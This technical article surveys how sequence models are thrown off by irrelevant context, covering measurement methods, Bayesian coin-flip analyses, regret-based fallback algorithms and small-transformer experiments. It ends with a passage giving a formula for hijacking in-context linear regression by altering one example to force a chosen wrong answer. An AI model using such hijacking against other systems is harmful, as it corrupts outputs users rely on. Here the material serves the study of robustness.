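# Robustness of sequence models to irrelevant context

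## What irrelevant context is and how the damage is measured

Robustness to irrelevant context is the degree to which a predictive model keeps giving the same answer when someone adds unrelated material to its input. For example, a language model given "The capital of Germany is" should continue with "Berlin". The right ending is still "Berlin" when "Computers are useful." comes first, but Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured a drop in the model's score for it.

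A language model is one kind of sequence model, a program that predicts the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. The elements can be bits or a robot's actions; in text they are words or pieces of words, known as tokens. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) gives the usual formula:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

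Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The query is the question or prediction task on which a tester scores the model, and the context is everything else in the input. The formula treats all earlier tokens alike, so the model has to learn during training to distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built around attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and copies a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. Attention lets a model use facts in the context that were not in its training data. It also allows in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in the context without any change to the model's weights. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by altering its weights. In fine-tuning, they continue training a finished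 model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs with a rule and update the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In adversarial training, they train the model on inputs altered to make it fail, paired with the correct answers.

### When context counts as irrelevant

Context c is irrelevant to a query q if, for every possible answer y,

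$$P(y\mid q,c)=P(y\mid q)$$

Context c is irrelevant to a query if, given the query, it carries no information about the answer. Statisticians call this conditional independence. An ideal predictor, whose probabilities match the true source of the data, would produce the same output with or without c. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) takes the same condition from Bayesian epistemology and tests whether models meet it by giving each question the evidence for a different question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% with no evidence to 53% with the mismatched evidence, and GPT-4o's fell from 73% to 70%.

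*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) tests whether the content of a model's answers depends on irrelevant context. In one example, the prompt opens by saying that Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera, and the model's answer for the original language of *A Hunting Accident* changes from English to Italian. The paper divides how often such an answer appears after its associated context by how often it appears overall, then takes the logarithm. The average was about 4, compared with the 0 expected if answers were independent of the context.

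The P in the definition is the distribution of the data source, however, not of the model, so whether a context is irrelevant can be disputed. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary documents tend to be about related things, so a model trained on such documents can reasonably treat an odd opening sentence as a sign of what kind of text will follow. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which can end figuratively in "love" or "football". A preceding sentence about Russia's primary language can steer the model towards the literal reading. Suppose 60% of the documents containing the phrase mean it literally, and a sentence about another country's language comes before the literal use three times as often as before the figurative one. By Bayes' rule, that sentence raises the probability of the literal reading from 0.60 to (0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3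 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.82. An ideal predictor would therefore respond to the sentence about Russia even though it contains no fact about Argentina.

A tester who pairs sentences with queries at random creates a new source of text, in which the two are independent by construction. A model can't tell from a single prompt that the source has changed, so some of the damage in these experiments may come from inference that would be sound for the original source. This doesn't help a user who wanted "Berlin", but it suggests training models on data that includes unrelated material.

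Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five classes. For their running example, they report the effect of each class as a change in the logit of "Berlin" (the raw score that the network converts into a probability).

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Class | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | golden | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | related | +1.8 |
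| Calculator. | random | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | irrelevant | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | counterfactual | −2.6 |

The French sentence helps, presumably because it shows what form of answer the query requires. The longer remark about computers hurts performance almost as much as an outright false statement.

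Conflicting context is a different problem from irrelevant context because it makes a claim about the answer. The right response depends on how trustworthy its source is, and a newer document should sometimes override what the model learned in training. Misleading hints also bear on the answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" to a maths problem, and people usually have some reason for asking such a question. They also used a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, which is irrelevant in the strict sense. Planted instructions raise the question of who may give the model orders, and researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

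These distinctions do not predict which kind of context does more harm. In Kim and colleagues' SciQ test, GPT-3.5 scored 57% with conflicting evidence, slightly better than with irrelevant evidence, while GPT-4o scored better with irrelevant evidence.

### Gaps, losses and gains

The basic experiment gives a model the same N queries twice. The clean input is the query with any evidence it needs and no injected material. The attacked input, so called even if nobody meant harm, adds irrelevant or adversarially chosen context. A distractor is a piece of injected material that does not help, and a hard negative is a distractor made to resemble the query or its evidence. Both inputs must contain the evidence, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of distraction with that of missing information. Kukreja and colleagues, for instance, keep both supporting passages when they add unrelated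 paragraphs to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two passages.

Let L be the number of queries that the model answers correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and G the number that go the other way. With A for accuracy, the clean–attacked gap is

$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}=\frac{L-G}{N}$$

*TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that process images, uses this identity to explain how accuracy can stand still while individual answers change. Two other measures take the clean score as their base:

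$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}\qquad \text{share of solved queries that fail}=\frac{L}{N\,A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without irrelevant context and 78 with it. Adding the context made it fail 10 questions it had solved and solve 8 it had missed. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, a relative drop of 2.5%, but 18 answers changed correctness and 12.5% of the solved questions failed. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides accuracy with the irrelevant context by accuracy without it, which gives 97.5% here.

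Irrelevant context can worsen some outputs and improve others, so that the changes nearly cancel in the average. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) reports that when a model was given passages taken from other questions, 3.7% of its outputs changed for the worse and 3.3% for the better. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) find the same cancelling in recent models and add two scores to measure what the average hides. Instability is the average size of the change per question, and worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-hit questions.

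Some of these changes are due to chance. McNemar's test compares losses with gains, and its statistic for the example is (10 − 8)² / 18, or 0.22, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 2-point gap is therefore no evidence of average harm. The 18 changed answers don't prove an effect either, because many models answer differently when asked the same question again. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering multiple-choice options changed closed models' answers about as often as simply repeating the question did, except in gpt-6-luna. A count of changed answers therefore needs to be compared with how many change when the model is rerun on the clean questions.

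A statistically significant result can still be an artefact of scoring. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) paired each question with the same distractor for all five models it tested, and found that a Hindi distractor raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on one multiple-choice test by 11.8 points (p < 0.001). The paper attributes this gain to the scoring method, which compared the probabilities of single answer letters, and does not count it as a benefit.

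Accuracy registers only whether the top answer is right. Log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, also registers how narrowly. The gap in log loss, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(y_i\mid q_i)-\log_2 p(y_i\mid q_i,c_i)\right]$$

where $q_i$ includes any evidence the query needs. If the correct answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and every rival stays below 0.4, accuracy does not move and log loss rises by one bit. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, observed something close to this. Their queries state that Sebastian lives in France and ask for the capital of Sebastian's country. Adding that Rowan drives a car and Daniel writes poetry left accuracy very high, at least when scored against other capitals, but the probability of the right word fell steadily with each extra fact. They report the probability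 with distractors divided by the probability without; minus the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the log-loss gap for one query. The measure has drawbacks. A few answers with tiny probabilities can dominate the average, and some commercial models do not expose probabilities at all.

The interpretation of a gap also depends on the starting level. Rajeev and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which can be described as a gap of 3 percentage points or a tripling of errors. Zhang and colleagues warn about gpt-4.1's result on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Its clean accuracy was 3.8%, so accuracy could fall by at most 3.8 points, and a small gap is weak evidence of robustness.

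### How hard the attacker tries

A gap also depends on how someone chose the context. Random context comes from a pool without regard to how the model responds. A stronger attacker tries several candidates on each query and keeps the one that does most harm. The strongest optimises the context against the model, revising it again and again in the light of the outputs. One formula covers all of them:

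$$A_{\text{attacked}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{c\in C_i}s_i(c)$$

Here $s_i(c)$ is the model's score on query i with context c, and $C_i$ is the set of contexts the attacker tries. Adding contexts to $C_i$ can lower the result or leave it unchanged.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran all three attacks on the same four systems. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 100, was 75.7 on clean paragraphs. It fell to about 43 with one randomly picked distractor, 31.3 with the worst of up to five, and 6.7 with ten words found by search. Even the randomly picked distractors were hard negatives, written to look like the question, so arbitrary text would probably have lowered scores less. The average was 46.1 when the search could use only common words and none taken from the question,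 so resemblance to the question evidently caused much of the drop.

Newer models show a similar spread. In *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seven of them averaged 84.3% accuracy on the original questions, 77.4% with distractors written in a single attempt, and 32.3% with distractors found by search.

Jia and Liang point out that taking the worst of several attempts also counts ordinary mistakes as damage from distraction. A model that errs at random 5% of the time has a 23% chance of erring at least once in five independent tries, even with no distraction. Their human readers' scores fell 13.1 points under the worst-of-five attack but only 3.4 with a single random distractor.

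The same concern applies to the tripled error rate of DeepSeek R1, because Rajeev and colleagues count a failure if the model errs with any of three added sentences. If the model has a 1.5% chance of error on a single clean run, three independent clean runs would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. The real figure would be lower because errors cluster on hard problems, but a fair baseline still needs as many tries as the attack. Individually, the three sentences multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0.

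Sampling irrelevant context at random gives a better estimate of harm in everyday use than searching for damaging context, provided the sampling pool resembles what users paste in. Searching is better for measuring vulnerability to a determined attacker, but a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better search might succeed.

### Helpful context as a control

A model that ignored its context entirely would have a gap of zero against every attacker described above, but it would be useless for questions whose answers are in a document.

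In *Context Matters* (2024), Schumacher, Haji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions about dated events, pairing each question with only irrelevant context. The tuned model scored 23.9% with no context and 24.0% with irrelevant context, so irrelevant context did not lower its accuracy. But with a passage that supported the answer, it scored 19.5%, compared with 64.4% for the untuned model. Fine-tuning on a mixture of context types gave 23.0% with irrelevant context and 79.7% with the helpful passage. Only the scores with helpful context distinguish the good remedy from the bad one, so a test of robustness needs to include both helpful and irrelevant context.

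Many remedies do badly when tested on both relevant and irrelevant context. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on eleven models with supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages, and none handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well. Kukreja and colleagues recovered 41–90% of the lost logit by restoring part of the network's internal activity to its context-free state, but this also removed 45–87% of the benefit of golden context.

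Irrelevant context can also harm a model's answers in conversation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects without new information, and separately how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Suppressing the unjustified changes can also make the model worse at correcting its mistakes.

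A control with relevant context can also change how to interpret apparent robustness. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether prompts and replies are safe, and irrelevant context barely affected most of them. Context that explained the user's request consistently improved their judgements on one dataset but had no significant effect on the other. On the second dataset, irrelevant context may have had little effect only because the judges were not using context at all.

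## Coin-flip predictors given a history from another source

For coin flips, a tester can calculate the best possible prediction exactly. This makes it possible to separate two kinds of damage from an unrelated history. The history may mislead even an ideal predictor, or a trained network may fall short of the ideal. The usual reference point is Laplace's rule, which gives the next flip a probability of heads of

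$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

after h heads in n flips. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use it as the exact Bayesian predictor for a coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

Suppose the history consists of 90 flips of one coin, 81 of them heads, and the query is the next flip of a different coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 82/92, or 0.891. Its expected log loss on that flip is

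$$0.1\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.891}+0.9\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.109}\approx 2.90\text{ bits}$$

With no history, the rule assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of exactly 1 bit. The gap between the clean and attacked losses is therefore 1.90 bits. Even a predictor given the true bias would have a loss of 0.47 bits, because the coin is random.

The damage fades slowly because the rule counts old and new flips equally. If the next 90 flips include 9 heads, the prediction returns to 0.5 only after the last of them. The rule's total log loss over those 90 flips is 138 bits, compared with 46 bits if it had started without the history. A longer history would do more harm because it would concentrate the rule's distribution over possible biases more tightly around the wrong value. Genewein and colleagues show that the variance of this distribution is at most 1/(4n) after n flips.

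### Predictors that allow for a change of source

Laplace's rule assumes that a single coin produced all the flips. A predictor can instead assign a 1% probability to the coin being swapped just after flip 90. It applies Laplace's rule both to the whole sequence and to the flips after flip 90, then takes a weighted average of the two forecasts. After each flip, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the forecast that did better. The new coin most often begins with a run of tails, and the table shows such a run.

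| Tails in a row after flip 90 | Weight on a swap | P(heads), swap allowed | P(heads), Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.857 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.743 | 0.872 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.461 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.235 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.156 | 0.845 |

The predictor still has an expected loss of 2.85 bits on the first flip, which it cannot avoid. But after four tails, its expected loss on the next flip is 0.56 bits, compared with 2.52 for Laplace's rule. Over all 90 flips, it loses at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, more than a predictor that started afresh, so its total loss is at most 53 bits instead of 138. If nobody swaps the coin, reserving 1% for a swap adds at most 0.015 bits to the total loss.

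In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied sequences of coin flips whose bias switches at unannounced points. One of their reference algorithms averages over every way of dividing the sequence into segments, with a separate count of heads and tails for each segment. Another runs faster by averaging over a smaller set of divisions. They trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 flips, and the best transformers predicted almost as well as the optimal algorithm for their training data. The networks had learned to discount old flips after a switch. They did less well on longer sequences or when the switching points came from a different distribution.

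Allowing for a change makes a model somewhat less accurate before one occurs. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found this in transformers that fit lines to data. Models without advance notice of the switch made larger errors before it than a model with notice, because they were already allowing for it. Their errors also took longer to fall afterwards. On a similar task, *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that longer runs of old examples raise the error after a switch.

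Training only on unchanging sources does not teach a network to allow for changes. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers trained this way with the exact Bayesian predictor for their training data. On coins the two were almost indistinguishable. They then tested a richer source, in which each token is a pair of symbols and each symbol follows its own table of transition probabilities. After 256 tokens they replaced both tables. At token 1,024 the transformer's loss was still 0.350 bits per token higher because of the change, close to the 0.345 bits calculated for the Bayesian predictor. The transformer therefore recovered slowly because it closely matched the ideal predictor for its training data, which contained no changes.

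Language models learn from text in which the topic often changes, and nobody can write down the ideal predictor for all of it. Coin flips in a prompt give a rough check of how models update their predictions. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors come mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models with Laplace's rule over 100 flips of coins with a fixed bias. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. This overconfidence would increase the loss caused by an unrelated history. A model that gave heads a probability of 0.99 after the 90 flips above would have an expected loss of about 6 bits on the next flip, instead of 2.90.

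An attacker who chooses the history can do more harm with fewer flips. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor trained on two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The best ten-flip history for predicting the 70% coin is therefore ten heads, even though that coin lands heads ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the worst history is ten tails, which leaves odds of about 18,000 to 1 against the 70% coin. The predictor would then need around 17 flips of that coin, on average, to return to even odds.

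### Why training on log loss gives a Bayesian mixture

The close match between these networks and Bayesian formulas follows from the way developers train them. Suppose that for each training sequence they first pick a source ν with probability $w_\nu$, such as a coin with a certain bias, and then generate the sequence from that source. Taken together, the training sequences follow the mixture

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

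The expected log loss of any predictor ρ on these sequences splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[-\log_2\rho(x)\right]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

H(ξ) is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ is from ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ equals ξ. Minimising log loss therefore pushes the network towards the mixture itself, whose forecast for the next symbol a after the history $x_{<t}$ is

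$$\xi(a\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(a\mid x_{<t}),\qquad w_\nu(x_{<t})\propto w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})$$

The weight on each source's forecast depends on how well that source explains the history. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. If the sources are coins with uniformly random bias, the formula reduces to Laplace's rule. If they include coins that someone swaps partway through, the formula gives a predictor like the one in the table.

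*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea by training networks on the outputs of randomly generated computer programs. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the result would be Solomonoff induction, a mixture over all computable sources in which simpler ones get more weight. This mixture includes sources that change partway through, so it can eventually recover from any computable change.

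### How a small training error can become a large one

Real networks only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for an approximation. They measure error by S(μ, ρ), the sum of the squared differences between ρ's probabilities and those of the true source μ over all steps and symbols. For the exact mixture, this sum is at most ln 2 × log₂(1/$w_\mu$), even over an infinite sequence. If μ makes up one part in 2²⁰ (about a million) of the training distribution, the sum is at most 14.

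Now suppose training stops with an excess log loss of η bits per sequence, so that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\le\eta$. Li and Teng prove that in any one source μ

$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

The constant in front is about 1.1. For a rare source, $w_\mu$ is tiny and the term η/$w_\mu$ can be enormous. Averaged over sources in their training proportions, however, the picture is much better:

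$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\left[S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi)\right]\le(\ln 2)\,\eta$$

The two bounds are compatible because a source that is rare in training contributes little to the average loss, so a network can have an excellent average loss and still fail badly on that source.

To show that the large term is unavoidable, Li and Teng construct a predictor that has it:

1. Take a source that always produces the same infinite string z. Choose an opening stretch y of that string to which the mixture ξ gives a small probability q.
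2. Let ρ copy ξ everywhere except for N predictions along z immediately after y. At those steps ρ gives each bit 50%.
3. Work out the cost in training. Replacing a forecast with 50/50 costs at most 1 bit, and a training sequence reaches each altered step with probability at most q. The total cost is at most Nq, so choosing N = ⌊η/q⌋ keeps it within η.
4. Run ρ on the fixed source. This source always begins with y, so ρ now makes all N bad predictions. The next bit is certain and ρ gives it 0.5, which produces a squared error of ¼ for each of the two symbols and a total of N/2.

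With an excess training loss of 0.01 bits and a prefix of probability 2⁻²⁰, N is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or 10,485 after rounding down. The predictor can therefore be useless for more than 10,000 steps even though its average training loss is within 0.01 bits of the optimum. The string can be simple, since the bits after y can all be zeros.

The proof shows that such a predictor can exist, but not that training would produce one. Gradient descent adjusts weights that many predictions share, so a network is unlikely to predict well after every string except one. Feder and Urbanke's transformers are some evidence against the worst case, because their loss stayed close to the calculated Bayesian loss on sources that their training data did not include.

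Li and Teng do not discuss irrelevant context. It is an inference from their result that an unrelated history spliced in front of a query can act as one of these rare prefixes. The inference needs some care, because every long string is improbable. Any particular sequence of 90 fair flips has probability 2⁻⁹⁰, yet networks predict fair coins without trouble. What matters is how often training included this kind of splice. Li and Teng have a version of the bound for this purpose. For a whole family of sources that makes up a share λ of the training distribution, the average excess error within the family is of order

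$$\log\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{\eta}{\lambda}$$

If sequences with unrelated openings make up one millionth of the training distribution and η is 0.01, the second term is 10,000. If developers raise that share to one hundredth and reach the same η, the term falls to 1. This is a reason to include unrelated histories in the training data. Including them also changes the ideal predictor, because the mixture then gives weight to sources that change, so it addresses both kinds of damage.

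Li and Teng suggest two alternatives, both theoretical. If developers can label the training sequences by category, they can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. Otherwise they can train on a higher power p of each sequence's log loss, so that rare large losses count for more. This replaces η/$w_\mu$ in the bound with its p-th root, where η is now the excess in the new objective, but it also introduces a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

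### Switching predictors when regret is too high

These remedies need someone to anticipate the kind of history that will cause trouble. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, look for a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent chooses step by step to defeat the model. No predictor can do well on every sequence in absolute terms, so they use a relative standard called regret. At each of T steps, a decision maker uses the model's forecast to choose an action and then receives a score U that depends on the action and on the symbol that appears. Regret is the average advantage of the best single action in hindsight:

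$$\text{Regret}=\frac{\max_{a}G(a)-G_{\text{model}}}{T},\qquad G(a)=\sum_{t}U(a,x_t),\qquad G_{\text{model}}=\sum_{t}U(b_t,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step t and $b_t$ is the model's choice, which may be random. G(a) is the total score from taking the same action a at every step, and $G_{\text{model}}$ is the model's total score. In the simplest case, the action is a guess at the next bit, and a correct guess scores one point. A model has low regret if the quantity above shrinks towards zero on every sequence as T grows.

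Always guessing the more probable bit cannot achieve this, because an opponent who can work out the guess can play the opposite. The guesser then scores nothing, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" scores at least half the points. Mohri and colleagues therefore have the decision maker choose randomly, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(√T × its expected score). With T = 1,024, a decision maker given a 60% forecast for a 1 guesses 1 about 99.8% of the time, and splits its guesses about evenly only when the forecast is very close to 50%.

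Combined with this rule, one very simple model has low regret on every sequence. The Polya urn model gives each symbol a probability of

$$\frac{1+\text{number of times it has appeared}}{\text{number of possible symbols}+\text{number of steps so far}}$$

For two symbols this is Laplace's rule. Its regret is of order (log T + log |A|)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions. Other models can do far worse. For example, a model that always assigns probability 1/3 to the symbol 1 will guess 0 almost every time, so it scores almost nothing on a string of ones.

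Laplace's rule handled the change of coin badly, but it is still the safe option because regret is a lenient standard. In that example, guesses based on Laplace's rule score roughly 90 points out of 180, because they are mostly right before the swap and mostly wrong after it. The best single guess also scores 90, so regret is close to zero. Guessing heads before the swap and tails after it would score 162. Low regret therefore rules out doing much worse than a constant guess, but it doesn't imply quick recovery from an irrelevant history.

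Mohri and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes any existing model and uses the urn as a fallback. Before each prediction, it goes through the sequence so far:

1. At every earlier step s, it works out which actions the decision maker would have chosen with the original model's forecasts, and which with the urn's.
2. It calculates the regret of both up to step s.
3. It checks whether the original model has fallen too far behind:

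$$R_s^{\text{model}}\ge R_s^{\text{urn}}+\frac{\ln|A|}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}}$$

4. If this has happened at any step, it returns the urn's forecast, and it continues to do so for the rest of the sequence. Otherwise it returns the original model's forecast unchanged.

The user sets α, which controls how reluctant the algorithm is to switch. Theorem 3.1 states what the procedure achieves. On any sequence, the regret of the new model is of order

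$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\log(|A|\,T)+\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\log T}\right)$$

and the distribution over sequences that it generates differs from the original model's by at most |A|T⁻ᵅ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same sequence.

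The first guarantee holds because the original model can accumulate only limited regret before the urn takes over. The second holds because a false alarm is unlikely. If the data come from the original model's distribution, its forecasts are correct and the urn can outperform it only by luck. The chance of a large enough lead at any given step, against any given action, is at most T⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾. Summing over T steps and |A| actions gives the bound.

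False alarms are rare because the algorithm switches only after a great deal of evidence. With 1,024 bits and α = 1, the distance from the original model is at most 0.002, but the threshold is so high that a switch is impossible before bit 116, even if the model is always wrong and the urn is always right. At the end of the sequence, a switch would require the model to be about 360 points behind. A shorter burst of errors after an unrelated history would not trigger the fallback. The algorithm also has to be given the scoring rule, although the paper extends the guarantee to unknown scoring rules when there are only two symbols.

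### Why a fixed context window prevents this

Algorithm 1 uses the entire sequence, but a transformer can use only a limited number of recent tokens. Mohri and colleagues prove that a model restricted to the last L symbols cannot always be made safe in this way without a longer window. The proof uses de Bruijn sequences, which are cycles of bits that contain every string of length L exactly once.

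For L = 2, one such cycle is 0011. A source that follows it produces 1 after 00, 1 after 01, 0 after 11 and 0 after 10. A second source always produces the opposite bit, so it either repeats a single bit forever or alternates between 0 and 1. Both sources start with two random bits, so all four pairs of bits are equally common in both. A model with a two-bit window cannot distinguish the two sources. If it predicts according to the cycle, it is wrong at every step on the second source and cannot detect this, because its past errors are outside the window.

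Theorem 4.1 concerns a window half the length of the sequence, L = T/2. For some original model, every other model with the same window either differs from it by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has regret above 1/24 on some sequence. Both bounds stay at 1/24 as T and L grow, so a window of a million tokens doesn't solve the problem if the sequence is twice as long.

Giving the new model a longer window solves the problem. If the original model needs L symbols and the new one can read L + Δ, Algorithm 2 uses the extra Δ symbols to check how well the original model has been doing. It runs Algorithm 1 from each of Δ starting points and averages the resulting choices. For decisions between two actions, the paper proves that the worst-case regret then falls as 1/√Δ, up to logarithmic factors, and that the new model's distance from the original is at most Δ⁻ᵅ (Theorem 4.2).

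### The experiment with small transformers

Mohri and colleagues show that a transformer needs only four extra layers to carry out an approximation of Algorithm 1. Whether training would find the right weights is a separate question, which they tested on sequences of 1,024 bits. They trained three small transformers, each with three layers:

- The baseline model learned from sequences in which each of the first 512 bits was a 1 with probability 1/3, and each of the last 512 with probability 2/3.
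- The urn model learned only from sequences generated by a Polya urn.
- The robust model learned from the baseline's data plus a selection of urn sequences.

They generated as many urn sequences as ordinary ones and kept the urn sequences on which the baseline's regret exceeded 1.5/√t at some position t. They then masked each of these up to that position, so that the masked part did not count towards the training loss. The robust model therefore learned how to continue after the baseline had failed, but not to generate the openings that caused the failure. Choosing sequences because an existing model does badly on them resembles adversarial training, which researchers also apply to examples in a prompt. The threshold at the last bit was 0.05, much lower than the 0.35 for Algorithm 1 with α = 1, so the bound on distance in Theorem 3.1 does not carry over to this model.

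The researchers measured regret on eight sources, with 128 sequences from each. One was the baseline's training source, and another was the same source with its two halves swapped. Two had a constant probability of 1/3 or 2/3, and in the other four the probability rose and fell in waves of different lengths. The robust model and the urn model had vanishing regret on all eight. On the training source, the robust model's regret was about −0.16, the same as the baseline's. Regret can be negative because a model that changes its guess halfway through beats any constant guess. The lowest possible regret on this source is about −0.17, because the best model is right two thirds of the time and a constant guess is right half the time. The robust model had thus kept what the baseline had learned about the training source.

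The reversed source is the closest to an irrelevant history, since its first half is misleading about the second. But none of the eight sources came from a search for sequences that would defeat the robust model, so the results provide little evidence about how it would do on sequences chosen to make it fail.

The researchers also measured how much the robust model differed from the baseline. They used the next-token distance, which is the average difference between two models' forecasts for the next bit on sequences from the training source. Since training is partly random, they trained the baseline twice with different random seeds and compared the other models with both versions.

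| Model | Next-token distance from the two baselines | Whole-sequence distance from the two baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the other seed | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| Robust model | 0.020 and 0.030 | 0.76 and 0.69 |
| Urn model | 0.153 and 0.166 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

On single predictions, the robust model is almost as close to the baseline as a second training run would be, and the urn model is five to ten times further away. The distance between whole sequences is much larger because small differences in each prediction add up over 1,024 bits. Even two baselines trained on the same data differ by 0.42. Theorem 3.1 shows that the whole-sequence distance is very small for an exact implementation of Algorithm 1, but it was much larger for the trained model, at 0.69 to 0.76.

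## Regression and classification with examples chosen by an attacker

An attacker who alters a single example in a prompt can sometimes dictate a model's answer. Researchers study this with linear regression. For each prompt, they draw a new hidden vector w and random input vectors x₁, …, x_M, and calculate an output yᵢ = w·xᵢ for each input. A transformer receives the M input–output pairs and a new input x_q, and has to predict w·x_q. It can learn w only from the pairs, some of which the attacker may have altered.

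An altered pair gives false information about w, so it is closer to conflicting evidence than to an irrelevant remark about cats. In principle, a model could use the other pairs, which are correct, to detect the false one. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tests whether transformers do this under hijacking attacks, in which the attacker aims for a particular wrong answer.

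### How one altered pair moves a prediction

The simplest model in their study has one layer of linear attention. This leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. After training on regression prompts, the model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^{\top}W\,x_q$$

where W is a matrix that depends on the trained weights. One step of gradient descent on the pairs, starting from w = 0, gives the same kind of prediction. If the inputs are single numbers and W is 1, each pair contributes y × x × x_q and the model takes the average. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the query is 1, so the right answer is 2.

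| Four pairs (x, y) | Contributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, −2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| (1, **34**), (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, −2) | 34, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |
| (**17**, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, −2) | 34, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |

The median of the four ratios y/x is 2 in every row. But linear attention takes an average, and one large term can move an average any distance. To reach a target $y_{\text{bad}}$ by changing only the first output, the attacker sets it to

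$$y_1'=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^{\top}W x_q}{x_1^{\top}W x_q}$$

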